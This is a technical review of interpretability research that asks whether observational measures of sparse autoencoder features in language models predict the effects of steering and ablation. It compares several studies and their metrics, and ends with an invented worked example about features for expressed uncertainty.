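For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

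$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so an answer that keeps mentioning boats but ignores the instruction scores 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, used half of the instructions to choose the best one, and reported its score on the other half.

The table gives averages over the four layers. ReFT-r1 is a direction that they trained for both tasks at once.

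| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in mean activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature that the label came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The SAEs' poor detection score was partly due to the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the SAE feature that best separated some training texts, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

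The linear probe is an even clearer case, since it was among the best detectors but steered poorly compared with most other methods. One likely reason is that a probe relies on the parts of the activation vector that indicate the concept most reliably. Suppose a concept raises two entries of the vector, but the first also varies for many unrelated reasons. A probe will rely mostly on the second. If later layers respond mainly to the first, adding the probe's direction will do little.

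Detection was also an easy test. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so a feature could do well on these texts by responding to vocabulary.

*SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when AI agents chose the features. Ten agents looked for features matching 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text and job postings, in Gemma-2-9B SAEs with 131,072 features. The agents could write test passages and see which features were active on them and how strongly, but they had no steering results, so they had to choose by observation.

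Tan and colleagues then scored each chosen feature on new texts. Their score for separating texts is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect separation. The best agent's features averaged 92.91, an AUROC of about 0.965, and the experts' features averaged 98.92. For steering, a judge rated from 0 to 4 how well the output expressed the concept. The steering score is this rating minus the rating of the unsteered output or of the output steered with a random direction, whichever was higher, as a percentage of 4. The best agent's features averaged 31.47, a gain of about 1.3 points on the judge's scale, and the experts' features averaged 57.75, a gain of about 2.3 points.

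Part of that steering gap comes from how the experts' features were found. Some came from public collections of features already used for steering, so someone had presumably seen them work. Choosing more strongly active features didn't help the agents steer much better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.65 on a measure of how highly its features ranked by activation, far below Claude Opus 5's 75.35, but its features steered slightly better (30.16 against 28.99).

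### Choosing features by what they promote

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, the researchers argue that SAEs did badly in Wu and colleagues' tests partly because of how people choose features. Their alternative is to choose by output score. Both the input score and the output score use the tokens that a feature's decoder direction $d$ would promote if the model applied its output step to it directly:

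$$\ell = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d)$$

Here $W_{\text{unembed}}$ turns the final activation vector into a score for each token, and LN is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. Let $L$ be the set of 20 tokens with the highest scores.

For the input score, the researchers take between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly, and collect the most active token from each into a set $T$. Then

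$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

If the boats feature is most active on "ferry", "boat", "ship", "yacht" and "trawler", and $L$ includes only "boat" and "ship", its input score is 2/5, or 0.4.

For the output score, the researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add the feature's direction at ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the token in $L$ that the model ranks highest and compute

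$$P = \left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\text{vocabulary size}}\right) \times \text{probability}, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

If steering with the boats feature makes "ship" the model's first choice with a probability of 0.6, and "ship" was very unlikely before, the output score is about 0.6.

The researchers scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most features had a score near zero on at least one of the two measures, and only a few scored high on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of each model, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

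One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the model had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81, but its input score was zero. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

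Next, the researchers steered with each feature and counted how many tokens from $L$ appeared in the text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Depth explains part of this difference, because features in later layers averaged about 0.8 before any filtering. The test is also somewhat circular, since the output score and the outcome depend on the same 20 tokens.

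Wu and colleagues' benchmark is a more independent test because a judge rates the text. The table compares steering scores on Gemma-2-9B.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
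| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper claims that filtering the features gives a two- to threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues' original scores. Compared with the researchers' own rerun of the evaluation, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, rerunning the evaluation changed the score far more than the filter did. The researchers suggest that a different sample of instructions or an inconsistent judge could explain the change from rerunning. The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods' averages include all concepts.

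Choosing features by output score probably helps, but it still left SAEs well behind prompting. Computing an output score requires steering the model, so the gain shows that a quick intervention helps predict the result of a longer one, not that observation predicts steering.

### Interpretable SAEs and useful SAEs

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares whole SAEs, rather than individual features, to test whether those with easier-to-label features also steer better. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they computed an average labelling score and an average steering score, using Wu and colleagues' method of judging text for 100 sampled features.

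They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of SAEs, they checked whether the one with the higher labelling score also had the higher steering score:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, which is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing an SAE.

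The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs: $\tau$ was 0.54 with about 50 features active per token and −0.22 with about 520. The negative value could easily be chance, because each level of sparsity had only 15 SAEs.

The researchers then tried a new way of selecting features. They amplified one feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. With $p_j$ as the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens,

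$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

A large change in $C_k$, up or down, marked a feature as a good candidate. Selecting features this way raised the average steering score across the three models from 0.149 to 0.339, compared with 0.260 for selection by output score. The paper reports a 52.52% advantage over the output score, but the advantage calculated from these averages is about 30%. The procedure also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, so the gain may be smaller on new concepts.

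The researchers report that the link between interpretability and steering disappeared after selection ($\tau$ = −0.069), but this figure relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to how well the selected features steer. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.3 and another's from 0.1 to 0.2, the first gains 50% and the second 100%, yet the first still steers better. More interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, so they had less room for a large percentage gain. Interpretability could therefore still predict which SAE steers best after selection.

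### Predicting wrong answers and correcting them

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of multiple-choice questions to test whether features that predict a model's mistakes can also correct them. Because these questions have correct answers, scoring them does not require a judge's opinion of the text, which steering scores depend on. They studied two small Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters.

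For each question, they recorded the margin $m$, the correct letter's score minus the highest score among the wrong letters. If the model gives 3.1 to the correct letter B and 3.6 to C, the margin is −0.5, and an edit must raise it by more than 0.5 to correct the answer.

Each probe could use up to 1,000 features to predict whether the model would be wrong. The average AUROC was 0.715 for activations at the final token of the prompt, 0.662 for the text of the answer options and 0.569 for the text of the question.

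#### The artifact screen

To screen out features that respond to the format of the questions, Nourbakhsh and colleagues presented each question in three layouts and with the answers in four different orders. They gave every feature four scores:

- the letter score measures how far its activation depends on which letter is correct;
- the template score measures how far it depends on the layout;
- the permutation score measures how much it varies when the answers change order;
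- the text score is its strongest association with things like topic and text length.

The template score, for example, compares different layouts of the same question, with the answers kept in the same order. It subtracts the feature's average activation on each question, then takes the share of the remaining variance that the layout explains. Suppose a feature has activations of 4, 1 and 1 on the three layouts of one question, and 6, 3 and 3 on those of another. Subtracting the averages leaves 2, −1 and −1 for both questions, so the layout explains all the remaining variance and the score is 1.

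They converted each score to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, and used the highest of a feature's four percentiles as its artifact risk. For example, a feature with percentiles of 0.35, 0.92, 0.40 and 0.60 has a risk of 0.92. A feature passed only if its risk was no higher than 0.80 in every setting that contributed to its selection.

This rule is strict because it ranks features against each other. If the four percentiles were unrelated, about 59% of features would exceed 0.80 on at least one in any one setting, however clean the features were overall. Passing the screen doesn't guarantee that a feature is clean, because the feature may depend on something that none of the scores measures.

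Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this and some other requirements, such as being active on enough questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues kept the 300 with the strongest evidence. They then estimated how directly each feature favours the correct letter over the wrong one:

$$\text{activation} \times d \cdot (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

Each $u$ is the direction that the model's output step associates with a letter. This estimate omits the effect of the remaining layers, but it should favour features with some influence on the answer. Selecting features by this estimate left 55.

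#### Few corrections

They edited one feature at a time, either at every token of the question or the options, or only at the final token. They set the feature to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they made the same edits to randomly chosen features that were active on the test questions.

| Where and what they edited | Edits | Average size of the change in margin | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
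|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options, selected features | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
| Question and options, random features | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |
| Final token, selected features | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Final token, random features | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
| Final token, HalluSAE features | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

Editing the selected features in the question and options corrected 0.189% of the cases the model had gotten wrong, compared with 0.058% for random features. The confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, so the selected features had more influence there. But editing them also made about as many correct answers wrong, and the direction of their effects wasn't stable when the layout or the order of the answers changed.

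The advantage over random features also depends on how one counts corrections. The 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of a feature and a question, because several strengths of the same edit often succeeded. The 8 corrections from random features came from 8 combinations. Counted this way, edits succeeded in 0.17% of the combinations tested, compared with 0.14% for random features.

The edits corrected few answers because they were too small. The smaller model gave a wrong letter a probability of at least 0.7 on 52% of all test questions, and the larger model did so on 39%. These questions account for more than nine in ten of each model's mistakes. The correct letter then has a probability of at most 0.3, so the margin is at most log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. A typical edit changes the margin by 0.187, which is far too little to correct such an answer.

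At the final token, editing the selected features changed the margin less than editing random ones did, even though the probes predicted mistakes better there than from the question or the options. By that point, the model has probably computed most of its answer, so its activations can indicate how uncertain the answer is even if no single feature can change the result. The probes could also combine hundreds of features, most of which the screen later removed, whereas each edit changed only one.

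#### The HalluSAE comparison

HalluSAE, which Chen and colleagues published in 2026, uses SAE features to detect when a model makes things up. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted it to their questions. They selected 100 features at the final token by estimated influence on the answer letters and trained a classifier on them to predict mistakes. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.775, but classifiers trained on random active features reached 0.761, so selecting features by estimated influence added little.

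Of the 711 features that its classifiers used, 679 (95.5%) had an artifact risk above 0.80 in every setting where a classifier used them. If the percentiles were unrelated, one would expect 59% to exceed 0.80 in a single setting. The median feature used by the classifiers was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the selected and random features.

Editing these features changed the margin about ten times as much as editing the selected ones, but it did not correct a detectably larger share of wrong answers. The probability of the correct letter changed by only about half a percentage point on average. Most of the large changes must therefore have happened where the model was already almost certain, since even a large change in the margin barely affects the probabilities there. The comparison isn't entirely fair to HalluSAE, because Nourbakhsh and colleagues left out its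 layer-selection stage.

### Forecasting the cost of steering and its side effects

Observation has done better at predicting how a feature will behave under steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly one has to steer. They defined a feature's steering cost as the smallest coefficient on a fixed list (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20) that raises a model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points.

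Their main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 decoder directions closest to it. It requires only the SAE's weights. Steering along one direction also moves the activation vector along similar ones. If a neighbour has a cosine of 0.4 with the steered direction, adding 5 units of the steered direction moves the vector 2 units along the neighbour's. When the neighbours also promote refusals, a smaller coefficient should therefore be enough.

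In Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between density and steering difficulty was −0.546 among the 73 features that reached the threshold, so features in crowded regions tended to be easier to steer. The neighbours of easily steered features also pointed more towards refusal, which fits the explanation. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at about −0.2, and disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B, density didn't predict steering difficulty among features that reached the threshold, and the features that never reached it tended to be in more crowded regions than those that did.

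Even in Gemma, density ranked features only roughly by the coefficient they needed. Khan and colleagues used density and two other measures to predict that coefficient for features left out of the fit, but the predictions explained almost none of the variance. This is partly because the list of coefficients was coarse. In one Gemma-2-2B test, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5.

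Another test on Gemma-2-2B compared density with a small intervention. The change in refusals at a coefficient of 1 correlated with the cost at −0.339, while density correlated with it more strongly, at −0.435. A quick trial is therefore not always more informative than observation, particularly when the trial is too weak for most features to respond.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* covers a broader sample, with 300 features in each of four language models. It adds each feature's direction with a coefficient of 1 and measures two outcomes. Stability is the average cosine between the change in the model's token scores in each context and the average change across contexts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the token scores.

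The predictors of stability include how crowded the decoder directions are, how often features are active together, and how broadly a direction affects the token scores. On features left out of the fit, the rank correlation between predicted and measured stability was 0.55 in GPT-2, 0.59 in Pythia-70M, 0.40 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B. How often a feature is active was a much weaker predictor.

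A further test used the features with the best and worst predictions to steer on new text. The table gives the averages, with an asterisk marking statistically significant differences. The predictions for GPT-2 used geometry alone.

| Model | Stability: predicted clean | Stability: predicted messy | Collateral: predicted clean | Collateral: predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.610* | 0.538 | 3.486* | 4.010 |
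| Pythia-70M | 0.879* | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433* | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209* | 0.281 |

The predictions worked for both outcomes only in GPT-2, and the most useful predictor differed between models. The method also requires steering with a few hundred features first to learn how the predictors relate to the outcomes. After that, it can rank new features without steering.

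The features easiest to steer may also have the widest side effects. In GPT-2, features in more crowded regions changed more features in the later layer (rank correlation 0.466). Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, so we don't know whether the crowded features that easily produced refusals in Gemma also changed more of the model's other behaviour.

### Why agreement varies

The table compares these studies.

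| Study | Observational measure | Intervention | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | How well a feature detects a concept | Steering, with judged answers | None: much better detection, no better steering |
| Tan and colleagues | How well a feature separates texts | Steering, compared with a random direction | Weak: agents came near the experts on separation, but reached about half their steering score |
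| *SAEs Are Good for Steering* | Input score | Output score | Weak: few features scored high on both |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | Average labelling score of an SAE | Average steering score | Weak: $\tau$ = 0.298 |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Prediction of wrong answers | Editing one feature at a time | Slight in the question and options, none at the final token |
| Khan and colleagues | Crowding of decoder directions | Smallest coefficient that raises refusals | Moderate for order in most Gemma tests, almost none for the exact coefficient |
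| *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* | Geometry, activity and effect on token scores | Steering with a coefficient of 1 | Moderate: 0.40 to 0.59 for stability |

Much of the difference seems to come from which outcome is measured. Stability and collateral describe the immediate effect of a small push, and predictors based on the decoder direction are closely related to that effect. To score well with Wu and colleagues' judge, steering a feature has to change a whole answer while leaving it fluent and relevant. Correcting a multiple-choice answer is harder in another way, because the edit has to favor the correct answer by more than the wrong answer's existing lead. None of the observational measures was designed to predict either of these outcomes.

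Steering strength matters too. A small push may have a predictable effect but be too weak to change an answer. Predictions from small pushes become less reliable for large ones, as Guo and colleagues found with attribution. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths and chose one for each concept, so they didn't have to predict the right strength. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used the same five edits for every feature, so some features might have corrected more answers at other strengths.

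The way researchers select features can make observation look better or worse at predicting the effects of intervention. Khan and colleagues kept only features that were more active on safety-related prompts and that changed the output when clamped, so density was used only to rank features that already had some effect. Similarly, in the toy-model audit, cosine similarity predicted specificity among matches that were active at all. Density might be less useful for finding features that have an effect in a whole SAE. Selection can also hide a relationship between detection and steering. If every feature in a study detects its concept almost perfectly, the small differences in detection can't explain large differences in steering.

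The studies also used different controls. Tan and colleagues subtracted the effect of a random direction, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues repeated their edits on random features. Khan and colleagues shuffled the density values among the features to test whether the correlation they found could be due to chance, and checked what each measure added to the prediction. Neither of Khan and colleagues' checks shows how much a random direction of the same length would raise refusals.

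## Why begin with observation, and when to go further

Skipping the recordings and steering with every feature would be a mistake, even though recorded activations predict the effects of interventions so unevenly. This is partly because steering with every feature would take a lot of time and compute, and partly because an intervention needs a hypothesis to test. But these reasons for beginning with observation don't always justify stopping there.

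### The case for observing first

One run of the model gives the activation of every feature on every token of a prompt. With 100 prompts and an SAE of 16,384 features, a researcher therefore needs only 100 forward passes to record everything. Steering with each feature at eight coefficients on the same prompts would take

$$16{,}384 \times 8 \times 100 = 13{,}107{,}200$$

generations. At one second each on a single machine, they would take about 152 days, and someone would then have to find a way to judge 13 million texts. A second layer would double the work.

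Recordings also show the model processing ordinary text without interference, so every activation in them is one that the model really reaches. Observation requires no steering coefficient, so the researcher can't mistake text broken by steering for an effect of the feature. The same recordings can be searched again to answer a new question, whereas answers steered at a coefficient of 4 are little help to someone interested in a coefficient of 2. Only observation can measure how often a feature activates in ordinary use, such as how many of a ferry company's customer conversations activate the boats feature.

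Many hypotheses also come from observation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an example from work by Lindsey and colleagues on how a language model writes rhymes. In a couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit", a feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model had started the second. This suggested that the model chooses its rhyme in advance, and further interventions confirmed it. Without this observation, nobody would have had a particular reason to intervene on "rabbit" at that point.

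### Looking for something nobody has named

Peng and colleagues use this example to divide the uses of SAEs into acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Steering a model to mention boats is a known-concept task, because the researcher has to specify the concept in advance. Asking which concepts predict clicks on news headlines is an unknown-concept task, because the researcher doesn't know the answer beforehand, though it may be a familiar concept such as surprise.

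Peng and colleagues point out that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks where the concept is known in advance. These include Wu and colleagues' steering benchmark and a set of 113 text-classification tasks, on which classifiers did no better with SAE features than with the model's own activations. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a reconstruction cannot contain more information about a token than the original vector does. But the SAE adds a list of candidate concepts that the original vector doesn't come with.

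In one method they describe, a researcher trains an SAE on vectors that each represent a whole text, picks the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks". To check it, the researcher can have a language model mark which headlines express surprise, then compare the clicks without using the SAE. This usually exposes a wrong label, so an unreliable feature does less harm here than it would in steering. But the check confirms only an association. To find out whether adding surprise to a headline would bring in more readers, someone would have to run an experiment on readers.

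*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later applied the same approach to language models' answers. It used 1,000 chat prompts to look for characteristics that set Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro apart from nine other frontier models. The SAE found larger differences, at lower cost, than two methods based on language models alone. Grok-4's activations aren't public, so the features had to come from a separate model that read the answers. Those features couldn't have caused the differences, so intervening on them wouldn't have explained the differences.

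Searching a whole dictionary does create a statistical problem. If a researcher tests 16,384 features at the usual 5% threshold, about 819 will pass by chance even if none is related to the outcome. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies SAEs to economic research, therefore pairs its search for hypotheses with methods for testing many of them at once. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses Model-X knockoffs, which give each feature an artificial copy. The copy has the same statistical relations to the other features but no connection of its own to the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it does clearly better than its copy, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. Knockoffs don't remove confounds outside the dictionary, such as the dates in the ships' logs if no feature had tracked them.

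The labels can also mislead. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses SAEs to look for types of reasoning step without naming them first. Ma and colleagues' experiments are a reason to check whether such features respond to the reasoning or to its stock phrases.

After spending much of 2024 on SAEs, Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view of what they are good for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but recommends building a dedicated dataset once a researcher knows what to study. It also recommends a time limit on exploration. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a line of work is promising, and expects researchers to show by the end of the exploration period that their insights lead to something testable.

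Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider acting on known concepts the more important problem. A list of interesting features is only a start for someone who wants to make a model refuse dangerous requests.

### A causal test need not be expensive

Steering with every feature would take 13.1 million generations, which is a good reason not to do it, but other causal tests take much less compute. The table assumes 100 prompts of 20 tokens, with about 50 features active on each token.

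| Study | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Record every feature | 100 forward passes |
| Estimate every feature's effect by attribution | 100 forward and 100 backward passes |
| Ablate each active feature separately | At most 100,000 forward passes |
| Steer with 50 chosen features and 20 random directions | 56,000 generations |
| Steer with every feature | 13,107,200 generations |

Attribution takes little more compute than recording, because a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass and covers every feature at once. But it needs an outcome that the model computes directly, such as the log-probability of "harbour", so it can't use a judge's rating of a whole answer, which has no gradient back through the model.

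Ablation takes fewer runs than steering because it has no coefficient to vary. It also only needs to be tested on active features, since setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. At most 1,000 features can be active on a 20-token prompt, so ablating each one takes at most 1,000 runs per prompt, less than 1% of the full steering study's total.

Steering takes less time when it is limited to a shortlist of features. At one second per generation, 56,000 generations take under 16 hours. But a shortlist drawn from an observational ranking may leave out the features that matter. In OpenAI's study of persona features, a shortlist of the top 30 by increase in activation would have included only one of the ten features best at producing misalignment.

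Steering with a random sample of the features a shortlist leaves out can show what it misses. If one feature in a sample of 50 has a clear effect, about 330 of the remaining 16,334 may have one too. That estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case, but one case would be enough to show that the shortlist is too short. Adding the features with the highest attributions would also help, because attribution was better than the observational rankings at picking features that respond to moderate steering.

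So limited resources are seldom a good reason to omit all causal tests. Lacking access to the model's weights is a better reason. The best is that the study makes no causal claim, as in the comparison of models' answers.

### Three designs that combine the two

Three papers from 2026 describe designs that begin with observation and then move to intervention. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) look for an automatic way to improve a model's answers. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) proposes a five-stage procedure for studying features and tries it on GPT-2 Small by having it complete sentences about Mary and John. The stages are stating hypotheses in advance, finding features, intervening on them, testing them on new kinds of prompt, and measuring how they would perform in use.

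The third design comes from a physics paper, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies PolarBERT, a model that processes the flashes of light recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT turns each event into a vector with 256 entries. A small network called the direction head uses this vector to predict which direction the neutrino came from.

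| | How they choose features | Further checks without altering activations | Intervention | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Highest correlation with correct answers, one feature per layer | Repeat with shuffled correctness labels | Amplify | Unsteered model and random features |
| Munigety | Most active when a given name is the answer | New objects, names and wordings | Ablate, singly and together | Prompts with other answers |
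| Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues | Best at separating two classes of event | New events, matched for brightness and other properties | Remove, overwrite or rescale | 20 features that are active about equally often |

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' design is the strictest. They split a million simulated events into five separate sets, so that they found features, confirmed them and tested their effects on different events. They also fixed the thresholds in advance. A feature counts as a candidate if it separates two classes of event with an AUROC of at least 0.75, and as validated if the result holds on new events and after matching for possible confounds. They call it causal for a particular head only if altering it changes that head's output by more than a fixed minimum and clearly more than altering the comparison features does.

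#### Features that pass observation and fail intervention

Their main validated feature is active on bright events with little noise, and it separated them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.79 after matching. But removing it increased the direction head's error by only 0.03 degrees, about the same as removing an unrelated feature. Replacing the whole vector with its average changed the predicted direction by 56 degrees, so the head depends heavily on the vector but hardly at all on this feature.

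Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same vectors to predict how wrong the direction head would be. Removing the same feature raised the predicted error by about 36% (on a scale that adds one degree to every error), far more than removing comparison features did. So a feature can be important to one part of a system even when it is useless to another. The direction head read only this vector, so a second path around the edit can't explain the null result.

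The features Cho and colleagues chose by correlation also passed testing at different rates across tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, they began with 31 features for each task and kept a feature only if amplifying it improved on the unsteered model's performance. They kept 27 for refusing harmful requests and 24 for MMLU, but only 5 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam. The rule, as they describe it, accepts any improvement, so some useless features may have passed by chance.

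Munigety's features partly passed. Each of the ten most selective features was strongly active when its name was the right answer, and ablating one reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67, from about 3.8. But with 15 such features ablated together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. The more selective features also tended to have smaller effects (*r* = −0.56), though with ten features this could be chance.

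#### A feature that fails observation and matters anyway

Beginning with observation can also exclude an important feature. One PolarBERT feature tended to be more active on brighter events, but it distinguished individual bright events from dim ones too poorly to pass validation. A strict reading of the protocol would have ruled out further testing, but Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested the feature anyway. Setting it to zero increased the direction head's error by 15 degrees on bright events and 11 degrees on dim ones.

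The feature still doesn't seem to signal brightness to the direction head, because both raising and lowering it from its normal value made the predictions worse. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues think it helps keep the vector in a form the head can use. If so, the feature is important but has no simple meaning. An observational screen based on named concepts is bound to miss features like this.

#### What an improvement shows

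Cho and colleagues' steering raised Gemma-2-2B's MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%. They reasonably treat the improvement as evidence that the features have a causal influence, but it doesn't show what the features influence. In one of their runs, steering reached 56.3%, while forcing the unsteered model to answer with A, B, C or D reached 55.4%. Much of the gain may therefore come from answering in the right format.

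Cho and colleagues reply that steering with only the features labeled by subject, such as medicine or mathematics, kept 89% of the gain. But those labels describe what the features respond to, and a feature that responds to medical text could still make the model more likely to answer with a single letter.

Their control with random features doesn't settle the question either. Its accuracy was 6.3%, which they describe as comparable to chance, but guessing among four options would give 25%. The random features probably stopped the model from giving usable answers. The comparison shows that choosing features by correlation avoids a great deal of damage, but a control that did less damage would better test whether choosing by correlation finds features that help.

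Side effects need a similar check. When Cho and colleagues tried several strengths of steering towards refusing harmful requests, refusals of safe requests rose from 2.4% to 21.9% at the standard strength, although they say the steering caused few such refusals.

Cho and colleagues amplified the features but did not ablate them in unsteered runs, so none of these experiments shows that the model ordinarily uses the features to answer correctly. That may not matter if the goal is to improve a model's answers.

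#### Detection that outlasts the causal effect

Munigety's results give a reason to stop at observation when the aim is detection. When the prompts changed from "When Mary and John went to the store" to a form like "After Mary and John arrived at the store", with other changes later in the sentence, the features stayed almost as active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A monitor that reads these features would still work, while an edit calibrated on the old wording would be about half as effective.

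As monitors, all ten features had an AUROC of 1.00, but the test was easy because a text search could also have passed it. It compared prompts where a feature's name was the right answer with prompts that didn't contain the name. The features would probably pass a harder test, since they were much less active when their name appeared as the wrong answer. Even on the easy test, the false alarm rate of a monitor with a fixed threshold rose from about 1% to 4% as the prompts changed, so observational claims also need retesting when the text changes.

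### Does a model use the same features for its own uncertainty and a person's?

In this invented study, a researcher wants to know whether a model describes its own uncertainty with the same features it uses for a person's. The model writes 200 sentences like "I am not sure whether the ferry runs on Sundays" and 200 like "Maria is not sure whether the ferry runs on Sundays". The researcher lists the features active in at least half of the sentences of each kind, then does the same with confident versions, like "I am sure that the ferry runs on Sundays".

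| | Own uncertainty | Maria's uncertainty | On both lists | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All listed features | 40 | 50 | 30 | 30/60 = 0.50 |
| Without those also listed for confident sentences | 15 | 18 | 8 | 8/25 = 0.32 |

Most of the original overlap came from features for things like ferries and Sundays. The remaining eight features are more common in both kinds of uncertain sentence than in confident ones. This doesn't show that the model represents its own uncertainty, because the researcher hasn't yet checked whether the model was uncertain about the ferry. It also doesn't show that the features helped produce either sentence.

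#### Confounds to rule out

Before intervening, the researcher should test some simpler explanations:

- Shared words. Both kinds of sentence contain "not sure". The features should also be active on "Maria has no idea whether" and on translations, and inactive on "The goat is not sure-footed".
- Negation. The features might respond to any negative statement, such as "Maria is not tall".
- The speaker. In "'I am not sure,' said Maria", the word "I" refers to Maria. This sentence helps to separate features for the first person from features for the model itself.
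- The source of the text. If the model writes about itself but reads about Maria in the user's prompt, the comparison mixes up writing with reading. Both kinds of sentence should come from the same place.
- Doubt in words only. A model can hedge about something it always gets right. The researcher can ask each question ten times, see whether the answers vary, and then record the features while the model gives one-word answers with no room to hedge.

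Suppose five of the eight features pass all but the last test. They are active on expressions of uncertainty in many wordings, but not on one-word answers to questions where the model's answers vary. The researcher should then call them features for expressed uncertainty. If they were also active on the one-word answers, that would be some evidence that they track the model's actual uncertainty.

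#### Steering and ablation

The researcher tests whether the five features can make the model express doubt by adding their directions while it answers questions it reliably gets right, and while it continues a story about a confident Maria. The researcher tests whether the model can express doubt without the features by ablating all five while it answers questions on which it normally hedges, and while it continues a story about a doubtful Maria. Both experiments need matched controls. The table is based on the assumption that these controls have little effect.

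| Steering adds doubt | Ablation removes doubt | What it would mean | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| To both | From both | The features contribute to both kinds of description | Patch values from one kind into the other |
| To both | From neither | They can produce doubt, but the model has substitutes or doesn't normally use them | Ablate them together with related features |
| To both | Only from Maria's | The model can express its own doubt without them | Look at features active only on its own uncertainty |
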